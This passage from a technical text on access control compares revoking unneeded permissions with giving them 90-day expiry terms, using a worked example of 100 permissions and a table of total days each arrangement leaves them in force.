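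Revoking one grant can also stop work that another still allows, if the same worker program serves both and is shut down. In Zhu and Wang's system, when the owner revokes one grant, the worker keeps running only if it can switch entirely to the other.

An example shows how good administrators would have to be for revocation to beat expiry. Suppose 100 permissions are no longer needed. Administrators notice 80 and revoke each after three days, while the other 20 stay in force until a clean-up 24 months later. The table gives the total days the 100 permissions remain in force. As before, an unneeded permission with a 90-day term has 45 days left on average.

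| Arrangement | Days in force |
|---|---|
| No end date, with revocation | 14,840 |
| 90-day term, with half of the unneeded permissions renewed at each review | 13,500 |
| 90-day term, with none of them renewed | 4,500 |
| 90-day term with half renewed, plus revocation | 2,940 |
| 90-day term with none renewed, plus revocation | 1,140 |

Revocation alone does slightly worse than expiry with mediocre reviewers. If administrators noticed 90 of the 100 permissions instead of 80, the total would fall to 7,570, and revocation would do much better than expiry with mediocre reviewers. Administrators would have to notice about 94 to match expiry with perfect reviewers.

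Almost all of the 14,840 days come from the 20 permissions that nobody noticed. Making administrators faster would hardly help, because the total would still be 14,600 days if they revoked the other 80 immediately. Adding a 90-day term to those 20 permissions would cut their total to 2,700 days, even if reviewers wrongly renewed half of them each time.
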